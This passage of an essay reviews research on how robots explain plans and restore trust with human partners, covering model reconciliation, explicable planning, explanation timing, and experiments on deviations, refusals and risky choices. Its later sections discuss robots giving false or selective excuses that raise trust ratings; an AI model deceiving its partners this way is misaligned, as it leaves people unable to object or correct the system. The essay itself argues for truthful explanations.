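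Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But the experiment had no control group that worked without explanations, so the increase may have come from practice or from working with a robot that never proposed an impossible route. The participants were also young, and 22 of the 27 were men. The models differed only in their maps, where anyone can see at a glance that a passage is open. A disagreement between the models about what the robot can do or is trying to achieve would be harder to show and perhaps harder to accept.

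### People are not perfect planners

Model reconciliation assumes that the person can find the best plan in any model, just as the robot's planner can. The second experiment casts doubt on this. When the proposed route was already the best on the participant's own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. When it wasn't the best, they should in theory have asked for one, but about 40% of the time they didn't. These percentages are rough because the 2018 paper counts 382 cases that called for an explanation, although 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324 cases.

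The threat of losing 400 points may account for many of the needless requests. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the missing requests mostly to the limits of human reasoning. They suggest relaxing the condition, so that a plan counts as explained if it is within a set margin of the best plan, or better than the few plans the person is likely to think of. With a margin of three minutes, "B is open" would be enough, because B would look only two minutes slower than A.

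A margin suits a partner who doesn't care about a couple of minutes, but it doesn't help one who has all the facts and can't work out what follows from them. The two models are then identical, so the method produces no explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which analyses AI systems' predictions rather than robots' plans, argues that an explanation can help people without giving them new facts if it saves them mental effort. By that reasoning, the robot should sometimes just state the totals: "A takes 14 minutes, B takes 6 and C takes 9."

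People also forget. Model reconciliation treats each update as a lasting change to the person's model, but a partner who heard about the rubble an hour ago may again expect the robot to take A. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose beliefs are biased by limited memory. A robot with such a model could estimate when its partner needs a reminder, though the paper doesn't cover robots' explanations.

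### When the robot has to guess the person's model

The 2017 method requires the person's model to be in the same planning language as the robot's own. Besch and colleagues consider this unrealistic for assistive robots, and their robot works from the user's question instead. Sreedharan and colleagues keep the shared planning language but let the robot mark some of the person's beliefs as uncertain. The robot then looks for a conformant explanation, which is one that is complete for every model the person might have.

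Checking all the possible models would be slow, because each uncertain belief doubles their number. The robot therefore checks only the most permissive model, in which every uncertain belief makes the task easier, and the most restrictive, in which every uncertain belief makes it harder. A plan that is optimal in the first and workable in the second is optimal in all the models in between.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its partner has heard about the rubble on A or the opening at B. In the most permissive model, A is clear and B is open, so A looks best until the robot mentions the rubble. In the most restrictive model, B is blocked, so the robot's plan looks impossible until the robot says that B is open. Telling the partner both facts explains the plan in both models. With 16 possible models, this search took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for finding an explanation for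 each model separately.

The same calculation can produce one message for several people with different maps. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information may annoy people and reduce their trust. The robot can shorten the message by first asking what its partner knows.

A robot can also refine its guess about the person's model during a conversation. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (*Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, 2025) assign a probability to each model the person might have and update these probabilities after every argument. Suppose the robot considers four models equally likely, and B is blocked in two of them. If the partner is 90% sure that B is blocked, those two models rise from 25% to 45% each, and the other two fall to 5% each. The method also adjusts for people who overstate or understate their confidence.

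Tang and colleagues tested the method on 184 people who debated with a software assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. They report that it outperformed earlier methods for estimating beliefs from arguments. Participants rated their confidence in each of the assistant's arguments and chose their replies from a list of three. A rescue worker on a radio won't rate arguments or pick replies from a list, so a robot would have to estimate confidence from ordinary speech.

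Another approach doesn't use the person's model, so the robot doesn't have to guess what its partner believes. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the person's question into a restriction on the planning problem. If the partner asks "Why not A?", the robot plans again with A required and reports that this would take 14 minutes instead of 6. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* applies the idea to systems that combine separate actions with continuous quantities, such as speed or battery charge. The comparison is easy to produce, but it doesn't mention the rubble, and a partner who thinks B is blocked won't understand how that route could take 6 minutes. The partner also has to ask the right question.

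### When no plan exists

If all three routes are blocked, the robot has no plan to justify, but its partner may still believe that one of the routes works. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), a logical account of explanation, calls for an explanation in this kind of disagreement, where a sequence of actions reaches the goal according to the user's theory but not the agent's.

The explanation then has to rule out every path that the partner thinks is possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes a method that checks the possible paths one at a time. When continuous quantities make a path impossible, the method looks for a smallest set of conditions that can't all hold. For a search robot, these might be that the battery lasts 20 minutes, the trip takes 25 and the robot can't recharge on the way. If any one of these were false, the trip could succeed, so the partner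 needs to hear all three. The thesis tests the method on models of an automated warehouse and a water-level monitoring system.

### Robots without a readable model

Model reconciliation compares statements such as "A has rubble", but a robot that has learned to act from examples or by trial and error may not store any such statements. A neural network can steer the robot away from route A even if no part of the network corresponds to rubble. The robot and its partner then have no shared vocabulary for comparing their models.

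*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* proposes building a local, approximate model in the person's own terms. The model only has to cover the situation in question. The system runs repeated trials to find out which concepts matter, and estimates how confident it can be in the resulting explanation. The book also covers what to do when the system recognises a concept unreliably or when the vocabulary lacks a word the explanation needs.

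The book uses *Montezuma's Revenge* to illustrate the problem, but a program can fail thousands of times in a video game without damage. A search robot can't repeatedly drive into rubble to discover what its controller avoids, so it would need a realistic simulator. The approximation can also be wrong about the cause. If the rubble in the training images was always in shadow, the network may be avoiding dark passages. The explanation "A has rubble" would then satisfy the partner, who wouldn't learn that the robot will also avoid a clear passage with a broken lamp.

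## Choosing between explaining, adapting and asking

A robot that has already chosen a route can only justify it, but one that is still planning has other options. If its partner expects route A, the robot can take A without explaining anything, even though A is slower. It can also announce where it is going without giving a reason, or ask its partner a question before it moves.

### Doing what the person expects

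In explicable planning, the robot looks for a plan close to what the person expects, even if that plan is not optimal for the robot. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) sets two conditions. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be close to optimal in the person's model of the robot.

Checking this requires a copy of the person's model, which robots rarely have. In *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019) used people's reactions instead. People directed a simulated search robot around a map with hidden obstacles and said after each action whether it made sense. Zakershahrak and Zhang trained a program on 34 of these runs to predict the answers, and a planner then favoured actions that people would probably accept. On four test problems, 82.0% of the planner's actions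 made sense, compared with 67.2% for an ordinary planner and 81.1% for plans made with human participants. The ordinary planner did equally well on two of the four problems, and Zakershahrak and Zhang had not yet tested whether the method improves teamwork.

Adapting also leaves the person's false beliefs in place. A partner who sees the robot enter A still thinks that A is clear and that the trip will take 4 minutes. A new mismatch arises by the fifth minute, and the robot has to mention the rubble anyway.

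### What a fact costs

Chakraborti and colleagues let the robot choose its plan and its explanation together. In the three-route example, suppose each fact the robot tells its partner counts as w extra minutes of driving. Route B takes 6 minutes, but the robot must explain two facts before B looks best to its partner. Route C takes 9 minutes, and the robot only has to explain that A has rubble. Route A takes 14 minutes and requires no explanation, because the partner already expects it.

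| Route | Total cost | If w = 2 | If w = 4 | If w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 + 2w | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| C | 9 + w | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| A | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

B is better than C when 6 + 2w is less than 9 + w, so when w is below 3. C is better than A when 9 + w is less than 14, so when w is below 5. The robot should therefore take B if a fact counts as less than 3 minutes, C if it counts as between 3 and 5, and A if it counts as more. It would take the fastest route with a partner who has time to listen, and the slowest with one who is directing three other teams.

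The published formula puts the weight on the driving instead of the talking. The robot picks the plan and explanation that minimise

number of facts told + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

and the plan must look optimal to the person after the explanation. Here α equals 1/w. B scores 2, C scores 1 + 3α and A scores 8α, so the robot switches from B to C when α falls below 1/3, and from C to A when it falls below 1/5. At α = 0 it gives the shortest possible explanation, however slow the plan.

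Even then, the robot may have to explain something. In a demonstration with a Fetch robot in a damaged building, the commander expected the robot to take a route that no longer existed. The robot could report one blocked passage and spend time clearing rubble from another, or report three changes to the map and take its best path.

The 2018 study by Chakraborti and colleagues compares these choices on disaster maps. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and required explaining 2.5 facts. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and required one fact, while plans that already looked best on the participant's map cost 16 and required none. If explaining each fact added w to the plan's cost, the best plans would have the lowest total when w is below 2, and the compromises when w is between 2 and 7.5. The first fact reduced plan cost by 7.5 and the later ones by only about 2 each, which suggests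 that a robot limited to one message can still avoid most of the extra plan cost. The three averages come from partly different maps, though, so the exact thresholds are not very informative.

The formula also assumes that a plan the person expects needs no explanation, yet participants asked for an explanation of such plans about a third of the time. They asked about the compromise plans roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, since neither looked best on their maps. So a compromise shortens the explanation but doesn't make the person less likely to want one. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, which is a reason to learn α for each person instead of fixing it for everyone.

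*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a looser version, in which the plan may still look somewhat odd after the explanation and the robot adds a penalty for any remaining oddity. In the example with three routes, if the robot says only "B is open", B still looks 2 minutes slower than A. Adding those 2 minutes gives 6 + w + 2, or 8 + w, which is always less than C's 9 + w, so under this version the robot would never choose C.

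Finding the best combination can be slow. With ten differences between the models, the 2017 search took between 53 seconds and an hour and a half on standard planning problems. But the robot needs to search only once per problem, and it can reuse the results if α changes because its partner gets busier.

### When the person acts too

So far the person has only watched the robot. When both act, the robot can sometimes avoid a mismatch by waiting to see what the person does. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) presents a method for a robot to choose among adapting, explaining, announcing and asking when it and the person disagree about which plans will work.

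In their example, a robot and a person prepare a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the person brews coffee or takes orange juice from the fridge. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass. If the person doesn't know this rule, the robot can let them pick a drink and then fetch the right container. If the robot has to go first, it can explain the rule, or announce that the drink will be coffee and fetch the mug. If the person has already chosen a drink but the robot doesn't know which, it can wait or ask. If the person has taken the juice and the robot can't reach the glass, it can only explain why the task has failed.

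The robot chooses as follows.

1. It keeps track of which plans it believes will work and which plans it thinks the person believes will work.
2. For each thing it could do or say next, including nothing, it simulates how the two of them might continue over the next three physical actions. It predicts the person's moves from the person's beliefs.
3. It scores each option from 0, if the task fails, to 1, if the task succeeds or can still succeed. When it is unsure what the person believes, it assumes the worst case.
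4. It multiplies the score by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for an announcement. Acting and waiting carry no penalty.
5. It takes the option with the highest score.

Suppose the robot has to go first and the person doesn't know the rule. If the robot fetches the mug in silence, the person is as likely to pick juice as coffee, so the score is about 0.5. Announcing coffee scores 0.85 and explaining the rule scores 0.9, so the robot explains. If the person can go first, waiting scores 1, so the robot waits and says nothing.

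An action that contradicts the person's beliefs scores 0, so the robot always explains an unexpected action before taking it. This is stricter than assigning a penalty to each fact, because it prevents even harmless surprises.

Zhang and Williams tested the method on breakfast tasks, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated tasks. Two copies of the program worked together, and no people took part. Given enough computing time, they succeeded more often and failed less often than two copies of a simpler program that assumed its partner shared its beliefs. When they didn't succeed, it was usually because they found no good action in time and did nothing. The program took longer to run when the two sides' beliefs differed more. A program is easier to predict than a person, and the method assumes that each side sees every action the other takes, which isn't true of a partner outside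 a building.

The penalties for a question and an explanation are the same, but telling the partner a short fact usually takes less effort than asking first whether they know it. Suppose there is an even chance that the partner already knows about the rubble on A. Telling them carries a penalty of w. Asking carries the question's penalty plus an average of w/2, because half the time the robot must still explain. Asking is therefore better only if the question's penalty is less than half the explanation's, and "Do you know about the rubble on A?" takes longer to say than "A has rubble". Questions make more sense when the robot needs to know something only the partner can tell it, such as which drink they want.

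### Expectations that change along the way

A person who watches a robot learns from what it does. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, account for this with what they call active explicable planning. In their example, a robot collects four valuables from a burning building. It avoids long corridors near the fire because heat can damage it, but its supervisor doesn't know this and expects it to take the shortest path. When the robot goes the long way round to the first item, the supervisor works out that it is avoiding the fire. The robot's most efficient plan would next cut through a short passage beside the fire, which would now look strange to the supervisor. A small detour around that passage is slightly less efficient but fits what the supervisor has just learned.

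To find such plans, the robot assigns a probability to each of the person's possible models, as in Tang and colleagues' method, but updates these probabilities after every action the person sees. It then scores a plan by averaging how likely the person is to expect each step when it happens and subtracting a weighted cost.

Hanni and Zhang tested this on 60 people online, who watched a simulated taxi choose four of eight guests to pick up. The four guests who lived far away paid double. Participants heard it was early morning, so they expected light traffic, but the traffic was heavy.

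| Plan | Guests collected | Payoff | What participants came to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the taxi | Two far, two near | 5.2 | Mixed views |
| Explicable | Four far | −2.4 | Light traffic, which was wrong |
| Active explicable | One far, three near | 4.2 | Heavy traffic, which was right |

The explicable plan lost money and confirmed a false belief. The active plan earned 1.0 less than the highest possible payoff but corrected the belief without using words. Participants also reported a lower workload with the active plan than with the cheapest plan (p = 0.016), though its advantage over the explicable plan was less certain (p = 0.064). However, the researchers asked participants about the traffic after every pickup, which may have made them think harder about it than a busy supervisor would.

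### Before, during or after the act

An explanation given afterwards can be shorter, because the partner has already seen that B is open. B's total is then 6 + w instead of 6 + 2w, and B remains the best route until each fact adds 8 minutes. But during the 6-minute drive, the partner watches the robot enter a passage that looks blocked, and may take over the controls.

Most systems explain only when someone asks. *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the robot anticipate surprise and explain beforehand, so that people don't mistake a sound decision for a fault. *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* raises the possibility of doing the same for remote operators, who may respond to a surprise by controlling the robot's every move and so lose the benefit of its autonomy.

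*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, proposes a rule for when a robot should justify its advice. In the paper's game, drones search a maze for buried treasure and recommend a path to a human player. The advice changes as the drones learn more, and a sudden change can look arbitrary. Under the rule, the robot should justify its advice only when the value of doing so outweighs the disruption of interrupting the player. That value depends on how much the reward the robot expects from its advice differs from the reward the player expects from their own plan, and on how much the recommended path differs from the one the player has in mind.

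value = the largest of a × D, b × T and c × D + d × T

The designers choose the weights a, b, c and d, and the penalty for an interruption, to suit the task. The robot calculates T by counting the squares that lie on only one of the two paths, giving nearby squares more weight. With a discount of 0.9 per square, a difference two squares away counts as 0.81 and one ten squares away as 0.35. The robot can't see the path the person has in mind, so it assumes they still intend to follow its previous advice, which will be wrong for anyone who ignored it.

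Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recordings of three 21-turn games and rated how useful a justification would be at various points, from 1 to 5. Justifying every turn scored 2.34 on average, and justifying every fourth turn scored 2.74. The rule scored 4.16 with five justifications per game, the same number as the four-turn schedule, which suggests that timing mattered and not just the number. But the raters weren't playing, and their ratings don't measure whether a well-timed justification improved a player's decisions.

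A larger online experiment used the rule to time the justifications and varied what they contained. Among 91 players, those who read a forecast of the results, such as how many treasures the new and old paths would yield, followed the advice on 83% of moves and found 8.9 treasures. Those who saw the drones' estimates of where the treasure lay followed it on 73% of moves and found 7.4, and those given no justification followed it on 71% and found 6.3. Players who saw the estimates took longer over each move but trusted the system more than those who read forecasts. The forecasts helped because the drones gave good advice. They would do harm if they persuaded people to follow bad advice, so Luebbers and colleagues recommend showing the evidence when the person is likely to know better than the robot.

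### Splitting an explanation and ordering its parts

A robot with several facts to explain can also spread them over the task, giving each one just before the action it explains. Suppose the turning for A comes first, and B and C share a corridor beyond it. The robot can say "A has rubble" as it passes the first turning, and "B is open" when it reaches the fork between B and C.

*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) presents three ways of splitting an explanation like this. The first ensures that no later fact makes an earlier action look wrong again. The second considers only the next action, on the assumption that busy people don't look back at earlier ones. The third allows for several equally good plans and gives no explanation as long as the robot's actions fit one of them.

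The researchers recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover while also solving puzzles. Participants didn't know at first that the rover had limited storage or had to calibrate its camera. They judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable. Two of the actions were in fact questionable because the researchers had inserted them at random.

| How the rover explained | Actions judged correctly | Actions questioned, on average |
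|---|---|---|
| Everything before the start | 80.4% | 7.26 |
| The same facts, split at random | 74.6% | 8.79 |
| Split so that all actions so far make sense | 85.8% | 5.25 |
| Split so that the next action makes sense | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| Split to fit any equally good plan | 87.2% | 4.94 |

People did better and reported a lower workload with the planned splits than with a single explanation. Splitting the facts at random was worse than not splitting them, probably because some facts came too late for the actions they explained. A robot that can't work out which fact belongs to which action should therefore explain everything at the start.

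The results come from only 94 of the 150 people, because Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded everyone who failed to spot the two inserted actions. The experiment shows that well-timed explanations reduce needless questions about good actions, but because of this exclusion it can't show whether they also make people more likely to overlook a bad one.

The order of the facts matters even when the robot gives them all in one explanation. In *Order Matters*, people explained the changes in an earthquake-damaged office to someone trapped inside. A program learned their preferred order from 66 responses and correctly predicted 23 of 27 new ones. The preferences depended partly on how much each fact changed the listener's plan, which suggests that people replan while they listen.

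In a second experiment, participants had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant after hearing which passages were dangerous. With the learned order, 26 of 27 people (96.3%) found the correct route. With a random order, 41 of 48 did (85.4%), and when the robot listed the dangers by their distance from the start, 8 of 12 did (66.7%). Workload scores were 41.9, 52.5 and 58.4, respectively. The difference in workload was significant, but one failure in 27 against seven in 48 could easily be chance. The researchers also excluded anyone who took more than four minutes, which may have removed the people most confused by a bad order.

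If the partner's effort goes into replanning, the best order for the two facts depends on when the robot speaks. Before the trip, the robot should say "B is open" first. The partner will still prefer A, and will switch straight to B on hearing about the rubble. If they heard about the rubble first, they would switch to C and then to B. During the trip, the robot has to mention the rubble first, because it passes the turning for A before it reaches the fork.

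## Explaining an unexpected act that the robot intended

A well-ordered explanation can convince the partner that B was the best route, but it may not restore the trust lost when the robot changed route without warning. Most researchers who study how to restore trust assume that the robot made an error and examine how it should apologise. Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, object that unexpected behaviour may not be an error, so an apology may not fit. An apology for a justified detour casts doubt on a good decision. The robot could express regret for the worry it caused without admitting a fault, but over a bad radio link the partner will probably hear "sorry" as an admission.

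A robot can surprise people by deliberately leaving an agreed plan, refusing an order, or exposing its partner to danger for the sake of the mission. In experiments, giving a reason helped in the first two cases, but in the third, the true reason made people think worse of the robot's intentions.

### Leaving the planned route

Lyons and colleagues had 148 people watch online videos of a robot searching a disaster area. The robot kept to its planned path in one video and left it in another. After each search, the robot and its human partner held a debriefing, in which the robot gave one of four kinds of explanation if it had left the path. When the robot left the path, viewers trusted it less and rated its ability, benevolence and integrity lower. They also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot. Trust fell least when the robot's explanation of why it had left the path showed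 that it was aware of its surroundings.

The shift in responsibility makes sense, because a robot that leaves the plan is acting on its own decision rather than someone else's. An explanation that mentions the surroundings probably helps by suggesting that the robot isn't lost. However, the viewers only watched, and the explanation came after the search, too late for anyone to take over the controls.

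In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested an explanation given as a robot left its planned route. Their 82 participants followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. In a training mission, the robot led them over a bridge as planned. In the next mission, it turned off the route before the river came into view. Half the participants got no explanation, while the other half heard that the robot had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

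Right after the turn, people who had heard the reason for it rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had heard nothing. Ratings had stayed stable in the first group and dropped in the second. The robot that explained the turn had also given short progress reports throughout, so the explanation was not the only difference between the groups. But those reports made no significant difference during training, which suggests that hearing the reason for the turn mattered most.

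The researchers then told half of each group that the shortcut had brought them in two minutes early. They told the other half that the riverbed was still partly wet, that quicksand had stopped them and that the mission had failed. Failure lowered the final ratings by 1.6 points compared with success, while the explanation still raised them by 0.8 points. The explanation's benefit did not depend significantly on the outcome, but with groups of about 20, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the failed missions, people trusted a robot whose stated reason turned out to be wrong more than one that made the same mistake without giving a reason.

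### Refusing an order

Refusing a request differs from leaving a planned route because a person needs the robot at that moment. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied refusals with a computer game in which 38 people searched a burning building with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when a player needed it for a fire, because it was helping someone else out of the building, which the player couldn't see. The robot came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

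Nineteen players received the message "I'm busy." The other 19 read that the robot couldn't come right then and that it needed to "go help someone evacuate the building first." Players rated their trust in the robot nine times during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | Before the refusal | Right after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Refusal with the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

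Giving a reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but with it trust almost fully recovered by the end of the game. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to being turned down and only later weigh the reason. The word "first" in the longer message may also have helped, because it implied that the robot would come afterwards, and players then saw it do so. "I'm busy" contained no such promise and is also rather curt. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reason from the effects of politeness and the implied promise.

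A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives much weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Average trust fell by 5.79 points among players who got the reason and by 6.35 among those who didn't, which is practically the same. Webb and colleagues still take this as a sign that the explanation helped, because only the second fall was statistically significant. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose among players who got the reason and fell among those who didn't, but the researchers don't report significance tests for these single items.

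If the pattern in the game holds for real teams, a robot shouldn't judge its explanation by its partner's first response. An annoyed reply over the radio doesn't necessarily mean the reason was bad, and explaining further would distract the partner while they fight a fire alone. The robot would do better to finish the rescue quickly and come back. The game couldn't show whether partners would then choose to call on the robot again, because players had to use it for some fires.

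### Putting the partner at risk

Most people would admire the robot's reason in the fire game, but a robot may also accept a danger to its partner to save time. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compares how people respond when a partner explains a dangerous event as an error and when it explains the event as a choice.

Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, each went on two virtual scouting missions. They had to search for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible while staying close to a partner that could detect explosives. For half of them the partner was a human soldier, and for the other half it was a four-legged robot that a researcher secretly controlled. In each mission, the partner first steered the student past one explosive, but later another went off a few metres ahead, without hurting anyone. Afterwards, in one mission,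 the partner said it had failed to give the right advice and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because "we had to keep moving". Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the partner on a five-point scale at three moments in each mission.

| Explanation | Part of trustworthiness | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
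|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the error explanation, all three ratings rose significantly, and benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After the choice explanation, only ability rose. Integrity stayed about the same, and benevolence fell below its level just after the explosion. Students also liked the partner less when it said it had made a choice.

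The researchers had expected an admission of weak equipment to hold back the recovery of the partner's perceived ability, and they offer two reasons why it didn't. The words "I failed" may have worked as an apology and shown that the partner understood what had happened. Students may also have blamed the sensor rather than the partner. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect", as if the sensor were separate equipment, like a detector carried by a soldier, and not part of the robot.

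Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. This could account for much of the rise in ability, which was similar in both missions. It can't account for the further fall in benevolence, because the same time passed in both. The two messages also differed in more than error and choice, since one admitted a failure while the other defended a decision. A partner that explained its choice and also expressed regret might therefore have done better.

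Ratings of the human and the robot followed the same pattern. This surprised the researchers, because in earlier experiments people had judged humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their results, which suggested that students would forgive the robot's choice more easily than the soldier's. But with 22 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Both partners were also game characters that could hardly interact with the student. Finally, students with no military background may object to a risk that soldiers would accept as part of the job.

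### When the reassuring reason is not the true one

In Bai and Chen's (2024) *Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations*, a robot departed from a person's instructions in a navigation task. It blamed a lapse of integrity, a lack of ability or an outside cause, or gave no explanation. According to Webb and colleagues' summary, trust recovered best when the robot blamed an outside cause, and blaming a lapse of integrity was the least effective explanation.

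This fits the other experiments, where the dried-up river, the person who needed evacuating and even the weak sensor were all causes outside the robot's priorities. Denying responsibility seems to work less well. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, people felt more uncomfortable when a robot denied a trust violation than when it apologised or offered compensation. Naming an outside cause may work better than a denial because it still tells the person why the robot acted as it did.

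Designers who want people to trust a robot have an incentive to make it always blame something else, even when that is false. In Kox and Hennekens's experiment, the explosion looked the same to students whichever explanation followed. If the partner had really gambled on the quick route, blaming the sensor would have left its benevolence rating 1.1 points higher than telling the truth, and its integrity rating 0.6 points higher. The integrity questions included whether the partner was honest, so it would have seemed more honest if it had lied.

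The experiments could hardly have found otherwise, because giving a false reason had no consequences in any of them. Players in the fire game never saw the person the robot was helping, so the robot could presumably have restored their trust just as well by inventing an evacuee. Students couldn't inspect the sensor. Everyone gave their ratings within minutes, and nobody found out afterward that the robot had misled them. These results show how people judge a reason they can't check. A team that works together for months, keeps records and talks to other teams will catch some of the robot's lies.

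### What the truth is worth, and what it costs

The main argument for a truthful explanation is that people act on what they hear. A scout who believes the sensor is weak will ask for a better one and then follow the robot onto the next fast route, where it will take the same risk. Knowing that the robot chose speed would let the scout keep a greater distance, ask whoever set its priorities to change them, or refuse to go. The false explanation may restore trust, but the danger remains and the scout loses the chance to object.

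Students were justified in lowering their ratings of the partner's benevolence, because it had put the mission ahead of their safety. Kox and colleagues similarly note that lower trust can be a sensible response and that both explanations may have helped students judge their partner more accurately. If the aim is calibrated trust, it is misleading to say that the choice explanation failed to repair benevolence, since the lower ratings did not come from a misunderstanding.

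A false excuse can also undermine the robot's other explanations. Model reconciliation works only if the partner believes each fact the robot gives them. Someone who has caught the robot inventing a sensor fault has less reason to believe it when it reports rubble on route A. Kox and colleagues add that deception nearly always damages trust if it leads to a bad outcome. The partner may also lose trust in the robot's designers and operators, whose priorities it follows. An excuse that blames the equipment serves their interests, because it spares them complaints about the priorities they chose.

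However, honesty may do harm in an emergency, because a partner who doubts the robot's goodwill may hesitate when speed matters. The size of this risk is unclear. Students in the 2025 experiment had to stay close to their partner and couldn't ignore its advice, so their ratings don't show what they would have done if they had been free to do otherwise. Those with a robot rated their willingness to take it on another mission at 2.5 on average after the choice explanation and 3.2 after the error explanation, but the difference was not significant.

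Webb and colleagues suggest that an emergency team may need only enough trust to finish its work. This weakens the case for a comforting lie, because a true explanation that restores some of the trust may be enough. A lie might still keep a frightened person from freezing on a collapsing staircase, but it would be safe only if the person didn't need the true reason for any later decision, which the robot would have difficulty determining. The robot could instead give a short message, such as "Keep moving, I'll explain outside", and the full reason once everyone is safe.

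Some of the loss of trust may come from telling people too late. The partner in the 2025 experiment revealed only halfway through the mission that the student's safety was not its first concern. Kox and colleagues think this may be one reason why the partner's perceived integrity didn't recover, since people can see withholding information as dishonest. They expect that stating the priorities beforehand would change how people react to the explosion, though they haven't tested this. Their best evidence is a comparable result from one of their earlier experiments, in which advice that came with a degree of certainty, such as an 80% chance of danger, led to more trust in general and to a smaller loss of trust when the advice was wrong.

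For the search robot, such a briefing could be a single sentence: "If I hear a survivor, I'll go there first, even if that means leaving rooms for later." The partner can then disagree while there is still time to change the plan. If the partner accepts it, a later turn towards a survivor may not surprise them. But the robot has to state the priorities that could conflict with what the partner wants. If it says only that it values safety and speed, the partner won't know which one it will give up when it can't have both.

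A robot can also mislead its partner without saying anything false. If it had several reasons for a turn, it could mention only the one that reflects best on it. Suppose masonry lies in the corridor, and the robot could climb over it but prefers not to risk its tracks. "Masonry is in the way" is true, but it leaves out the preference that led the robot to turn. A useful check is to ask what change would have kept the robot on its route. If a different priority would have done so, the explanation should mention the robot's actual priority as well as the masonry.

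*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an online study in which people watched videos of robots on an inspection task and read different explanations of the robots' behaviour. Adding the history of what had happened increased trust and helped people keep an accurate mental model, but only when the explanation also gave the context. Some explanations without context made people overconfident in their understanding.

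### Three explanations of one detour

Suppose masonry half fills the main corridor, and the robot's microphone has picked up knocking from the far end. The robot could climb over the masonry in ten minutes. A side passage would get it there in three, but rooms 4 and 5 would go unsearched for now. Its planner ranks signs of life above the agreed order of rooms, so the robot takes the side passage. When its partner outside asks why, it might give any of the following three answers.

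**"Masonry has blocked the corridor, so I had to take the side passage."** This is probably the most reassuring of the three explanations. It gives an outside cause, which worked best in Bai and Chen's study, and shows awareness of the surroundings, which worked best in the study by Lyons and colleagues. But it is false, because the robot could have climbed over the masonry. The partner will assume that the robot had no choice and that it keeps to the agreed order whenever it can. The next time the robot hears knocking when the corridor is open, it will surprise the partner again, and the first explanation will look like an excuse. The explanation also omits the two facts the partner most needs: that there may be a survivor and that nobody has searched two of the rooms.

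**"Sorry, I took a wrong turn. My position sensor is drifting."** The 2025 experiment suggests that this answer would protect the robot's benevolence and integrity ratings, but its ability rating, which started at 4.0, recovered to only 3.0. The partner in this case has a joystick and, if they think the robot is lost, may well steer it back to the corridor and away from the knocking. This makes it the worst of the three answers, even though it sounds modest and takes the blame. It would be the right answer if the sensor really were drifting.

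**"I hear knocking at the far end, and the side passage is seven minutes faster than climbing over the masonry. I haven't searched rooms 4 and 5. I'll go back to them afterwards."** This answer is true and includes the priority behind the robot's decision. It explains why the robot turned and what it has noticed around it, as the most effective explanations in Lyons and colleagues' videos did. It also mentions someone who needs help more urgently, as the robot's longer message did in the fire game. Judging by that game, the partner may still be annoyed at first and accept the decision later.

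In the third answer, the robot also admits a trade-off, and admitting one lowered benevolence in the 2025 experiment. The listener in that experiment was in danger, though, while the delay here affects anyone lying in rooms 4 and 5. The partner may find this trade-off easier to accept, unless a colleague went missing near room 4. None of these experiments tested how people react when a robot puts one stranger ahead of another.

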